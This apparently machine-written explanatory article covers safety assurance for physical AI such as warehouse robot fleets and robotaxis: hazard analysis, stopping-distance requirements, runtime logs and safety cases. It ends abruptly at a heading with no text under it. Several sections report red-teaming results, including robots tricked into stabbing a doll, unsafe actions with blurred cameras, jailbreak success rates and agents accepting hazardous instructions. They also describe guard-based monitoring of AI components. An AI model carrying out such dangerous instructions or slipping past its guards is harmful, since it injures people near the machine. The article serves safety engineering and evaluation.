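# Assuring physical AI systems in operation: traceability, verification and runtime observability

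## Physical AI systems and the three kinds of safety evidence

A physical AI system is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses a learned model to help choose its movements, and carries them out. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples of physical AI, also called embodied AI, include driverless taxis, inspection drones and many newer warehouse robots. A bad movement command may reach the motors within a fraction of a second, so a person may not have time to reject it as they could a chatbot's bad answer.

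Three kinds of evidence help show that a physical AI system is acceptably safe and remains so in service. Traceability is a record that links a hazard, a requirement, data, a model version, a test result and a particular machine, so that an engineer can find out what that machine is running and why. Verification means showing by test, analysis or proof that the system meets its stated requirements. Runtime observability is the ability to tell from signals and logs what the running system perceives, decides and does, and therefore whether it still meets those requirements.

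Different people usually hold each kind of evidence. Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI in Action*, summarise a panel at the SAE World Congress, a yearly meeting of vehicle engineers, and note that many companies still keep AI development, safety and operations in separate departments. One of their examples is a company deploying a strong model without enough monitoring. The paper reports practitioners' opinions and no experiments, so it is better evidence of what worries them than of how often these problems occur.

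### What is in use in late 2026

Driverless taxis have the best published figures. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It served 15 US cities in late October, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from California's state regulator to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or roughly 357,000 a week. Rides are a poor measure of exposure because nearly half the miles carry no passenger, and pedestrians and cyclists encounter the empty cars too.

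In its own comparison covering five metropolitan areas, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over its driverless miles than it would expect from human drivers. Its safety page describes such data as retrospective and says that Waymo judges readiness through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Crash data from driverless miles cannot be used to judge readiness beforehand because it is collected only once the vehicles are driving.

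Robots in factories and warehouses are far more numerous, but most of them involve little learning. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, cite the International Federation of Robotics for about 5 million industrial robots in use, most of which repeat a single task, such as spray-painting cars. They write that logistics robots already sort goods and move pallets, while the more versatile AI machines remain unreliable. They report that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and give a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. The projection does not show how many of those machines will do useful work, or how many will do it near people.

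### A fleet of 100 warehouse robots

The example here is a hypothetical fleet of 100 robots that share the aisles of one warehouse with people on foot. Each robot has a wheeled base and an arm, and is controlled by a vision-language-action model, a learned model that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. Each robot works 250 eight-hour shifts a year, or 2,000 hours, so the fleet works 200,000 hours a year.

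Over that many hours, the fleet will regularly produce faults that are rare on any one robot. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 robot hours. An engineer who watches one robot for a month of shifts, about 170 hours, has less than a 2% chance of seeing it, yet the fleet will produce it about 20 times a year. Rachman and colleagues make a similar point with a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and so makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements a day. A hundred such robots would make 10,000 mistakes a day. Most would be fumbled grips that hurt nobody, so the count alone doesn't measure danger, and somebody has to work out which mistakes matter.

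### One instruction, from camera to wheels

The warehouse software sends a robot the instruction "move to the target pallet". The robot's first data come from cameras on its body and wrist, counters on its wheels, and a laser scanner close to the floor. Dust and low sun degrade the pictures, and a knock can turn a camera a few degrees. Engineers can log the images, their time stamps, their brightness and any missing frames. Missing frames are easy to catch, but a camera that points slightly the wrong way is much harder to catch because every frame still looks sharp and normal.

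Repairs can do the same kind of damage. Li and colleagues say that a model trained on simulated 1080p images (1920 by 1080 pixels) will fail when used with a real 800 by 600 camera. This is probably too strong as a general rule, since many vision models shrink every image to a fixed size anyway. But the two formats also differ in shape. If both cameras cover the same height of scene, the 800 by 600 camera covers a quarter less width, and resizing can't recover the missing part of the scene.

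Next, software combines the sensor readings into a state estimate, which covers where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what it is carrying. Wheels slip on a wet floor, so the wheel counters may register 2.0 metres when the scanner's view of the walls has shifted by only 1.7. The 0.3-metre gap is a useful sign of an error. Two aisles that look alike are a worse problem, because the sensor readings can then all match the wrong place.

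The vision-language-action model takes the latest images and the instruction, often with the state estimate, converts them into lists of numbers, and computes the next short movement, such as how far to move forward, how much to turn, and whether to raise the hand or open the grip. Moments later it repeats the computation with new images. It may select the wrong pallet, or select the right one but take a path through the spot where someone is kneeling.

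Older designs split this work between a perception program, which lists the objects in view, and a planning program, which picks a route around them. An engineer can check whether the kneeling person is on the list. A model that goes straight from image to movement produces no such list unless its builders add one. Li and colleagues write that these end-to-end designs compute more efficiently but are harder to interpret, and so need more validation and testing after development.

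At this stage, engineers can still log the input, the model version, the output movement and, in some designs, a score for how probable that movement was according to the model. A high score is only weak evidence that the movement is correct, since a model can also assign a high score to a wrong one. Engineers call it a silent failure when a system keeps operating with apparent confidence on an incorrect representation of the world.

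Repeating the instruction does not settle much either, because one good run is weak evidence about the next. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at the test-equipment maker Keysight, says the same prompt often fails to give exactly the same output. He attributes this to the AI learning, though a model with fixed weights can also vary its output if it samples randomly.

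The motion controller is ordinary software that turns the requested movement into motor commands, typically hundreds of times a second, and keeps speed and acceleration below set limits. An unexpectedly heavy carton can make the arm overshoot. Engineers have good signals for detecting such errors because they can compare the commanded position with the measured one at every instant. But the two positions can match even when the robot is doing something dangerous, because the arm may be following a wrong path to the millimetre.

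A separate safety controller, a simple computer that does not use the learned model, runs alongside this chain. It reads the floor-level scanner and the emergency stop buttons, and cuts power to the motors when something enters a protective zone around the robot. It logs the time of each stop, the size of the active zone and any self-test faults. Its coverage is limited because the scanner sweeps one flat plane at about shin height, so a hand reaching across a pallet passes above it. The zone also has to shrink when the robot approaches a pallet, or the pallet itself would trigger a stop.

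The motors and brakes come last. Whether the robot stops before reaching a person depends on its speed, the delay before braking and the condition of its brakes. A worn brake lengthens the stop even if the software is unchanged. The signals to keep are motor current, temperature and the measured length of each stop.

### Hazard, risk and the words that go with them

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm or a raised load. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. In the Semiconductor Engineering article, David Garrett of the chip company Synaptics recalls a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger in 2022 because the child had not withdrawn his hand before the robot made its move. The arm was a hazard in every game, while the risk depended on how often a hand was still over the board and how hard the arm could press.

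Garrett tells the story to explain lockout zones, areas that people must keep out of while a robot moves. A chess opponent has to reach into the zone, and warehouse staff have to walk the aisles, so a fence would not work for the fleet. The robots instead need safety functions, which are functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person comes too close. Engineers build these on safety-rated sensors, controllers and brakes. The makers of this hardware have shown that dangerous failures are rarer than a stated rate, often by fitting two channels that check each other. A vision-language-action model has no comparable failure rate, which is the main reason to keep the safety controller separate from it.

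Every safety claim holds only under declared operating conditions, which cover places, speeds, loads, lighting and people. Vehicle engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The panel that Li and colleagues report on wanted companies to set these limits early, because they determine what data to collect and what to test. For the fleet, the conditions might be dry, level floors, lit aisles, cartons up to a specified weight, and adults with an hour's training.

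Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a model operates and those in its training or test data. In Semiconductor Engineering, Ransalu Senanayake, who runs a robotics laboratory at Arizona State University, gives the example of a self-driving car that behaves erratically when someone puts an object in the middle of a traffic cone. He adds that shifts may be slow, cyclic, temporary or permanent. In the warehouse, dust gathering on a lens over months would be a slow shift, winter sun through the loading doors each afternoon a cyclic one, a spill a temporary one, and a supplier's change to black wrapping a permanent one.

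Distribution shift can occur while a robot is still within its declared operating conditions. The black wrapping breaks no limit on floor, light or weight, but it makes the pallet unlike any in the robot's training data. A monitor that checks only the declared limits would raise no alarm.

### One near miss, with and without the evidence

A technician replaces the broken body camera on robot 41 with an 800 by 600 spare. Two days later, the robot reaches its target pallet and swings its arm over it. A worker at the far corner is leaning across to pull off a loose label, and she is in the strip of the scene that the new camera cuts off. The scanner's beam hits only the pallet, and the protective zone has already shrunk for the approach. The arm passes ten centimetres from her forearm, she pulls back, and the robot finishes the task. The robot has violated the requirement that its arm stay still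 while anyone is within reach, but it registers no fault.

Suppose the company has good runtime logs but no other safety evidence. Once the worker reports the incident, engineers can replay the images and see that she was not in view when the arm began to move. They cannot tell whether this is normal for all 100 robots or specific to one, because they have no test results to compare it with and no record of the new camera. They may well retrain the model even though it was not at fault.

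If the company had only the verification report, it would know that robots of this type passed 2,000 staged approaches with a person beside the pallet. That result is accurate, but every robot tested had a wider camera than robot 41. The company would need a parts record to discover that the report no longer covers robot 41. With no logs either, its only evidence against the 2,000 passes would be the worker's account.

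A traceability record alone would contain the camera's part number, Tuesday's date and the requirement that the original camera helped to meet. But technicians change parts every week, so the entry would give nobody a reason to worry about this change in particular.

With all three kinds of evidence, the investigation takes perhaps a day. The log shows when the incident happened and which strip of the camera image was missing. The record shows that the robot's camera had been replaced and that six other robots have the same replacement. Test engineers repeat the staged approaches with that camera, and the robot fails. The company takes the seven robots out of service and keeps the other 93 working.

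Even then, the investigation started because a person reported an incident that had not hurt her. The fleet generates 800 robot hours of logs a day, and no one is going to watch them. Without her report, the near miss would have gone unnoticed unless an automatic check had flagged it. For instance, a check at startup could compare the image size from each of the robot's cameras with the size on record.

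## What testing the model alone can and cannot show

Retraining the model would not have prevented robot 41's near miss, because the fault was in a replacement camera. Much robot safety research, however, is about the model itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful instructions and avoid harmful actions. Testers try to provoke them into causing harm, a practice called red-teaming. Researchers also measure models' physical common sense with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with agreed answers.

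### Training and red-teaming

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. They put together 40,000 examples of hazards and good responses to them for safety training, along with a benchmark of 1,092 single-moment tasks and 540 longer sequences.

Robocurve, a company that tests physical AI under real conditions, has red-teamed actual robots. In one test, it laid a baby doll beside a baguette and told the robot to stab the object that was not the bread. According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, the robots exceeded Robocurve's limit for acceptable risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the testers blurred the camera images. Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد*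 reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model refused to stab the doll but put a can on a lit burner and a tool in a toaster.

Both accounts are second-hand, from British newspapers. The testers were also looking for failures, so 27% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. The rise to 88% is more worrying for a warehouse, where dust can blur a lens without anyone intending it.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

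Google DeepMind has published several versions of ASIMOV, a physical safety benchmark. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.0, which is based on US emergency-room records covering about 500,000 injuries a year at roughly 100 hospitals. The researchers used a Gemini model to turn these records into short scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Five people answered the safety questions for each scenario, and the researchers dropped those on which the five disagreed too much.

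The text part has 319 scenarios. The model has to choose the most likely injury and its severity, then judge how a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would change the risk. The video part has 287 generated clips of five to ten seconds, 94 of which show a realistic injury. In this part, the model also has to give the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury.

The remaining part has 164 images, each paired with a limit on the robot's body or task, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm. The model might have to point to every object the robot can safely lift. It fails if any of its points lands on an object that breaks the limit.

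GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models from three companies in September 2025, identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of text scenarios on average. The top scores were lower for judging an action's effect (74%) and how severe an injury could be afterwards (66%). GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks on video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. On the images, the models violated the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They were best at naming a danger described in words and much weaker at connecting a picture with the limits of a particular body, which is closer to what a robot has to do.

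Newer models have since replaced all three, and training can also improve the result. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 further images with written reasoning steps. These steps listed every object, marked whether it met the limit, and pointed only to those that did. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding or penalising its outputs, and penalised the model for pointing to any forbidden object. The resulting model had the lowest violation rate of the models they compared. But the same process generated the training and test images, so the gain may be smaller with a real warehouse camera.

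Because the benchmark has 319 scenarios, even a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%, and only for scenarios drawn in the same way.

Later versions cover more of a robot's job. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and requests human help when uncertain. The planning model directs other software, including the model that moves the robot.

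ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November 2026, with 1,500 prompts meant to make a robot do something dangerous. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* gives a safety rate of 98.8% for a system using Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose Google model, and 73.5% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planning model from July. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives 99.5% for Argon. The two outlets may be describing different set-ups, and both figures come from the company that built the model and the test. If each prompt counts once, 98.8% means 18 successful attacks. If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

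### A right answer and a dangerous movement

Whether a robot moves safely also depends on things outside the model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the safety of embodied AI in *From bits to atoms* and divide a robot system into four layers. The bottom layer contains sensors, motors and power. Above it are the operating system and messaging software, then perception and decision-making, which includes the learned model, and then the cloud services that deliver updates and collect data. They observe that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. Their survey shows how harm can spread through a system but does not establish how often this happens.

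An error in the state estimate can spoil a good decision. Suppose wheel slip has left the robot 30 centimetres from its estimated position. If the model decides to set a carton down 50 centimetres from a worker's feet, the real gap may be only 20 centimetres.

Repairs and updates can have a similar effect. In ASIMOV, the model's written instructions include the robot's limits. Suppose a technician fits a gripper rated for 6 kg, but the instructions still give the limit as 10 kg. The model follows its instructions correctly when it selects an 8 kg carton, but the gripper drops it. A software update that raises the arm's acceleration limit could cause the same accident with the original gripper.

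Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* lists the physical workspace, along with sensor placement, delay, payload and motor limits, among the factors that can change the consequences of the same model output.

Suppose a worker kneels on a pallet at the edge of an aisle and leans out across a robot's path. Her legs are off the floor, so the laser scanner detects nothing in its protective zone. The model identifies her when she is 2 metres away and correctly commands a stop. The robot is travelling at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. It keeps that speed from when the camera captures the image until the brakes engage, and then slows down. Its stopping distance is therefore speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

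| Condition | Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.50 m | Stops 50 cm short of her |
| Heavy carton and worn brakes | 0.5 s | 0.8 m/s² | 2.16 m | Hits her at 0.5 m/s |
| Slow network | 0.8 s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.95 m | Stops 5 cm short of her |
| Heavy carton, worn brakes and slow network | 0.8 s | 0.8 m/s² | 2.61 m | Hits her at 1.0 m/s |

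A test of the model's answer would give it full marks in all four rows. The numbers are invented, but network delay is a real concern. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, the robot system Google announced in November, runs on cloud servers, which adds delay.

The example also assumes that the model commands the stop as soon as the worker comes into view. In the ASIMOV video test, Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last safe moment by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 1.1 metres in that time, so a stop that late would cause a collision even in the normal case. Some of the measured error may come from the human answers, because the researchers kept clips where the raters' times had a standard deviation of up to a second. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) gives an average error of 0.96 seconds for the newer planning model, but the figures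 aren't comparable because that test involved finding events such as the moment to stop pouring coffee.

Some benchmarks assess movement. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) uses the model's outputs to drive a simulated arm and builds risks into the tasks, which reveals unsafe behaviour even when the arm completes the task. This could expose a model that reaches the right pallet by a dangerous path, but it could not detect a worn brake unless the simulation included one.

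### Rehearsing and undoing an action

People who want separate safety methods for robots often argue that physical actions are irreversible. A software agent that edits a database can first work on an exact copy in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the real system. It can show a person the planned changes in a dry run, and an engineer can restore a backup if the real edit goes wrong.

The equivalents for a robot are only estimates. Stanford Law School notes that a simulation may simplify friction, visibility, sensor noise or human movement, so a model may pass in simulation and fail in the building. A log contains what the sensors measured, which may differ from what happened. Restoring a backup cannot undo an injury such as a crushed hand. Because physical actions are typically irreversible, Feng and colleagues treat recovery as a separate part of safety and want ways to limit the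 damage after a failure as well as ways to prevent one.

Irreversibility alone doesn't separate physical actions from digital ones, because many digital actions are irreversible too. A company cannot take back medical records once strangers have copied them, and a customer may never recover money sent to a thief. Some physical actions are also easy to undo. A robot that puts a carton on the wrong shelf can usually move it back.

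The time available for checking is a better distinction. Nobody can unsend an email, but it can wait in a queue for an hour while someone checks it. There is no time for such a check when a robot is already moving towards a worker, and stopping the robot may itself cause harm if it is holding a heavy load overhead. This distinction has exceptions too, since automated trading also happens too fast for a person to approve each step.

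Software actions can also be rehearsed more accurately than physical ones, though again the difference is one of degree. A copied database responds to an edit much as the original would, whereas a simulated floor only approximates the grip of a real one. But a sandbox contains no real customers, so it can't show how they will react to an email. The irreversibility argument is strongest for fast or forceful movements near people and weak for a robot slowly restacking empty boxes at night. For the warehouse fleet, it means a person cannot approve every movement, so engineers have to set limits on speed, force and distance in advance.

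### Hazards that distance sensors cannot detect

Such limits can't catch every hazard. A household robot could obey every limit on speed and force while handing a child a hot pan, and the child would still be burned. In a warehouse, a robot might hand someone a knife blade-first, or put leaking bleach next to an acid cleaner. The floor scanner measures distance, so it can't tell a knife from a roll of tape. The danger depends on what the objects are and who is nearby, and in this fleet only the learned model processes that information.

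Conventional safety functions leave many of the model's decisions unchecked. But collision avoidance is still unsolved for this fleet, whose scanner misses the worker leaning out from a pallet, so this case does not justify putting most safety research into the model's decisions.

*SafeAgentBench*, a 2024 benchmark, tested robot-planning agents in simulated homes. The agents rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The same review finds that embodied benchmarks remain concentrated in household simulators, so even good results would be weak evidence that an agent is safe in a warehouse.

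*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes AGENTSAFE, a benchmark that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many agents perceived the hazards but still failed to plan or act safely. The ASIMOV-Jailbreak results suggest that newer models refuse much more often, but the two benchmarks use different prompts, and ASIMOV-Jailbreak doesn't require agents to complete a safe plan.

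### Trusting the model, or needing to trust it less

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two approaches to systems that contain AI. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek confidence in the AI component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. Engineers who take the dependability perspective try to trust that component as little as possible, and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that check its behaviour while it runs and keep its failures from causing harm.

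Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective because they take assurance to require a rational case that harmful failures will stay below a stated bound, such as one in a million demands. Testing alone can't support a bound that low, so engineers of conventional critical systems also rely on a near-complete understanding of how their designs work. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for learned models, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque.

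A guard reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the model issues a dangerous command in one of every 1,000 approaches to a pallet, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those commands. If the guard's misses are independent of the model's errors, a dangerous command gets through in one of every million approaches. Engineers would need about 3 million failure-free approaches to establish that rate directly with 95% confidence, but only about 3,000 failure-free trials for each of the two component rates.

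Stanford Law School gives the example of a model and a safety layer that use the same camera. If a pallet blocks the view, the safety layer may confirm the model's mistake. The combined failure rate could then be much closer to one in 1,000 than to the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards often need AI themselves. A guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other vehicles, which is hard without machine learning. They therefore describe a spectrum based on how much the safety argument relies on the AI behaving well. They also suggest layers of guards, with a simpler or different system checking any guard that uses AI, until the last layer is conventionally engineered.

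The fleet's scanner and safety controller could be that last layer for people in the aisles, but they offer no protection against a knife held the wrong way round. The company can either rely partly on the model's ability to recognise a knife or keep knives out of the goods the robots handle. Excluding knives is easier to justify, but the maker of a household robot can't exclude hazards such as hot pans from people's homes.

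In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells people not to use its robotics models in safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, warns that a similar stopping feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A warehouse could use such a feature as an extra precaution, but it would still need a safety-rated stop.

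A model developer can run ASIMOV without visiting the warehouse. Stanford Law School argues that the organisation deploying the system has to understand the integrated product well enough to judge its risks, however many suppliers contributed to it. That organisation can include the developer's results in its safety case, alongside evidence about the machine and the site.

| | Safety work on the model | Assurance of the robot in operation |
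|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | A model version, usually with set questions, images or a simulated body | A particular robot, including its model, sensors, controllers and brakes, at a particular site with people |
| Main evidence | Benchmark scores, refusal rates and red-team findings | Hazard analysis, tests on the actual hardware, parts and software records, operating logs and near-miss reports |
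| Timing | Before release of the model and again for each new version | Before deployment, throughout operation and after changes to parts, software or site |
| Responsible party | The model developer, sometimes with outside testers | The robot's maker or integrator and the company operating it |

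## Turning hazards into requirements that can be checked

Before anyone can test the fleet, the company has to decide what the robots must do and what counts as a failure. Engineers do this in four steps. They declare the operating conditions, look for hazards within those conditions, write safety requirements that control the hazards, and decide what evidence, monitor and log entry each requirement needs. A monitor is a component that checks the running system and raises an alarm when the system breaks a stated condition. Engineers usually repeat these steps several times because a newly found hazard may force them to narrow the operating conditions.

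### Declaring the operating conditions

"Dry floors, lit aisles and trained adults" is a reasonable start, but a robot can't act on it. The company could specify at least 200 lux of light, cartons of up to 10 kg and a top speed of 1.2 metres a second. It also has to decide how to detect when a condition no longer holds. A robot can measure light and weigh a carton, but it can't tell a trained adult from an untrained one, so the building needs doors that open only for trained staff.

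*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains why these limits need more attention when no human is in charge. A pilot is expected to avoid flying in extreme weather, but an autonomous machine must itself refuse a job outside its limits. It also needs a safe response to sudden changes in conditions, such as the lights failing while a robot is carrying a carton.

Stopping is not always the safe response. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that became stranded in large numbers, in one case after a concert overloaded the nearby phone network. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. If all 100 warehouse robots stopped in place during a power cut, some might block a fire exit, so the company should add blocked exits to its list of hazards.

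### Finding hazards when no part has failed

An older way to find hazards is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers work out how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. For example, a worn brake makes a machine take longer to stop, and a dirty scanner window may hide a person. FMEA is good at finding faults like these, but because it starts from a failed part, it can miss hazards that arise when no part has failed.

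Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that all work correctly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is meant to find such interactions. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of every controller, human or machine, with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. Finally, they look for the causes of unsafe commands and write requirements to prevent them.

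One such command tells the fleet's safety controller to shrink the protective zone around a robot as it approaches a pallet. The four types of unsafe command are:

- The command is missing. The pallet triggers a stop, and the robot blocks the aisle.
- The command comes when it shouldn't. The zone shrinks while a worker is standing beside the pallet.
- The command comes at the wrong time. The zone shrinks several metres too early, where people still cross the aisle.
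- The command lasts too long. The robot drives away with the smaller zone still active.

All of these can happen without a broken part. Wheel slip could cause the early command by making the robot's estimated position closer to the pallet than its actual position. An FMEA might list wheel slip as a navigation error without connecting it to the size of the protective zone.

Evidence that STPA finds more hazards than other methods is encouraging but limited. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. They concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is Google's own estimate of what might have happened, and it concerns software rather than robots.

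The method also creates a lot of paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of entries could grow exponentially. Even without exponential growth, 20 commands could produce 80 unsafe control actions, and five causes for each would make 400 entries to keep up to date.

FMEA is still necessary alongside STPA. Bloomfield and Rushby consider current AI so unreliable that it is a significant source of component failure. The fleet needs FMEA for its scanners and brakes, and STPA for the ways the model, the safety controller and the staff affect one another.

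Vehicle standards divide hazards in a similar way. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, including software defects as well as broken parts. Koopman and Widen note that the standard implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly implements its design. ISO 21448 adds hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or technical limits of the system. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

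The fleet's floor-level scanner has such a technical limit. Even without a fault, it misses the worker kneeling on a pallet, whose position is the triggering condition.

Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi crash that suggests how a gap in the specification could cause harm. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of the robotaxi, which braked but still struck the person. After stopping, it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. A requirement to stay still after hitting someone would have addressed this, and the warehouse robots need one too.

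Under ISO 21448, engineers search for unknown hazardous situations until they judge the remaining risk reasonable. Koopman and Widen object that this assumes engineers can write a sufficiently complete specification before deployment. ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, but warehouse engineers can use the same method and will face the same difficulty.

### How far away must a robot see a person?

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives an example of a robot in a warehouse aisle. Or's formula adds a safety margin to the stopping distance used earlier:

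distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + margin

Or's robot travels at 1.2 metres a second, takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres. It covers 0.30 metres before the brakes engage and 0.45 metres while braking, so with the margin it needs 0.95 metres.

Suppose a pallet blocks part of the view, leaving only 0.8 metres reliably clear. This is the measured distance minus the largest possible measurement error, so a reading of 0.9 metres with an error of up to 0.1 metres would count as 0.8 metres. The highest safe speed, v, satisfies 0.25v + v²/3.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, which gives about 1.04 metres a second.

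The robot has to slow down before it gets there. If it is still travelling at 1.2 metres a second when it detects only 0.8 metres of clear space, it can stop in 0.75 metres, but doing so uses three-quarters of its margin. To keep the full margin at that speed, engineers would have to halve the delay to 0.125 seconds.

Or's calculation works for a person standing still. The robot takes one second to stop from 1.2 metres a second, including the delay. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the sensors have to detect her at 2.45 metres. If she could step out from behind a pallet only 0.8 metres away, the robot would have to move at no more than about 0.18 metres a second. That is too slow to be useful, so the company would probably keep people away from blind corners or put extra sensors there.

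The calculation also shows what to log. In Or's example, the robot relies on an old map that still shows the aisle as clear, and the motion controller accepts the speed command because it treats the map as current. A log of speeds alone would make this look normal, so engineers also need the clear distance the robot was using and the age of the data it came from. The clocks on the robot's components also have to agree closely, because at 1.2 metres a second, an error of 50 milliseconds misplaces the robot by 6 centimetres, nearly a third of the margin.

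| Requirement | Evidence before use | Monitor | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes engage within 0.25 s of a sensor reading that calls for a stop | Timing tests with the processors and network fully loaded | A timer that slows the robot when sensor data is too old | Times of the reading, the command and brake engagement, accurate to 10 ms |
| The sensors detect a person at 2.45 m, after allowing for measurement error | Staged approaches in the dimmest permitted light, with people standing, crouching and carrying boxes | Scanner self-tests and a check for blocked views | Clear distance, possible error and age of the data |
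| The robot never exceeds the safe speed for the clear distance | Analysis of the speed-limiting code and driving tests | A comparison of measured speed with the current limit | Both speeds |
| The robot brakes at 1.6 m/s² or more with a 10 kg carton | Test stops with the brakes at their wear limit | A comparison of each stop with its expected length | Length of the stop and weight of the carton |
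| After touching anyone, the robot stays still until a person releases it | Contact tests with a dummy | A contact sensor that holds the stop | Times of contact and release |

### Why "avoid harm" is not a requirement

If a company replaced the whole table with "The robot shall avoid harm", engineers could not test that requirement because it does not specify which harms count, how often a failure is acceptable or in what conditions the robot must succeed. The team responsible for the model might take it to mean refusing dangerous instructions, while the team responsible for the brakes might take it to mean stopping quickly, and both might fail to notice that nobody is responsible for the worker leaning out from a pallet. A robot that never moves might also appear to comply, even if it is blocking a fire exit.

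A number makes a requirement easier to check only if the wording around it is clear. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives requirements for a simulated delivery vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. Under one requirement, the vehicle must not hit the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". This probably means that at most one mission in ten may end in a collision, but read literally, it could mean that only one mission in ten has to be free of collisions.

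Another of their requirements limits the time in an unsafe zone to 20 timesteps. Their hazard analysis found that the danger came from about 20 timesteps in total, but the requirement leaves out the word "cumulatively". A vehicle that makes three visits of 15 timesteps each would therefore pass if the limit applies to each visit, but fail if it applies to the total. Engineers can test for this kind of ambiguity by having two people who haven't spoken to each other apply the requirement to the same logs and seeing whether they agree on which runs failed.

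### A safety case for stopping

Once the company has requirements and evidence, it can put them together in a safety case. Suppose its main claim is that, within the declared operating conditions, the robot stops before any part of it touches a person. The company could support this with four smaller claims:

- The sensors detect people early enough. The evidence is the staged approaches. The assumptions are that people have their feet on the floor and walk no faster than 1.5 metres a second.
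- The safety controller slows or stops the robot in time. The evidence is the timing tests and the analysis of the code. The assumption is that no later software update has added to the delay.
- The brakes stop the robot within the calculated distance. The evidence is the test stops. The assumptions are a dry floor and brakes within their wear limit.
- The arm stays folded while the robot drives, and stays still while anyone is within its reach. The evidence is a set of staged pallet approaches. The assumption is that each robot has the same cameras as the robots in those tests.

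The stopping-distance calculation connects the claims about detection, timing and braking. If any one is false, the other two are not enough to support the main claim.

Writing down the assumptions makes it easier to see where the argument could fail. Robot 41's replacement camera breaks the assumption about the arm tests, and the worker kneeling on a pallet breaks the assumption about feet on the floor. The main claim itself does not cover a person who walks into a robot that has already stopped, or a carton that falls from the gripper.

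### What UL 4600 and AMLAS add

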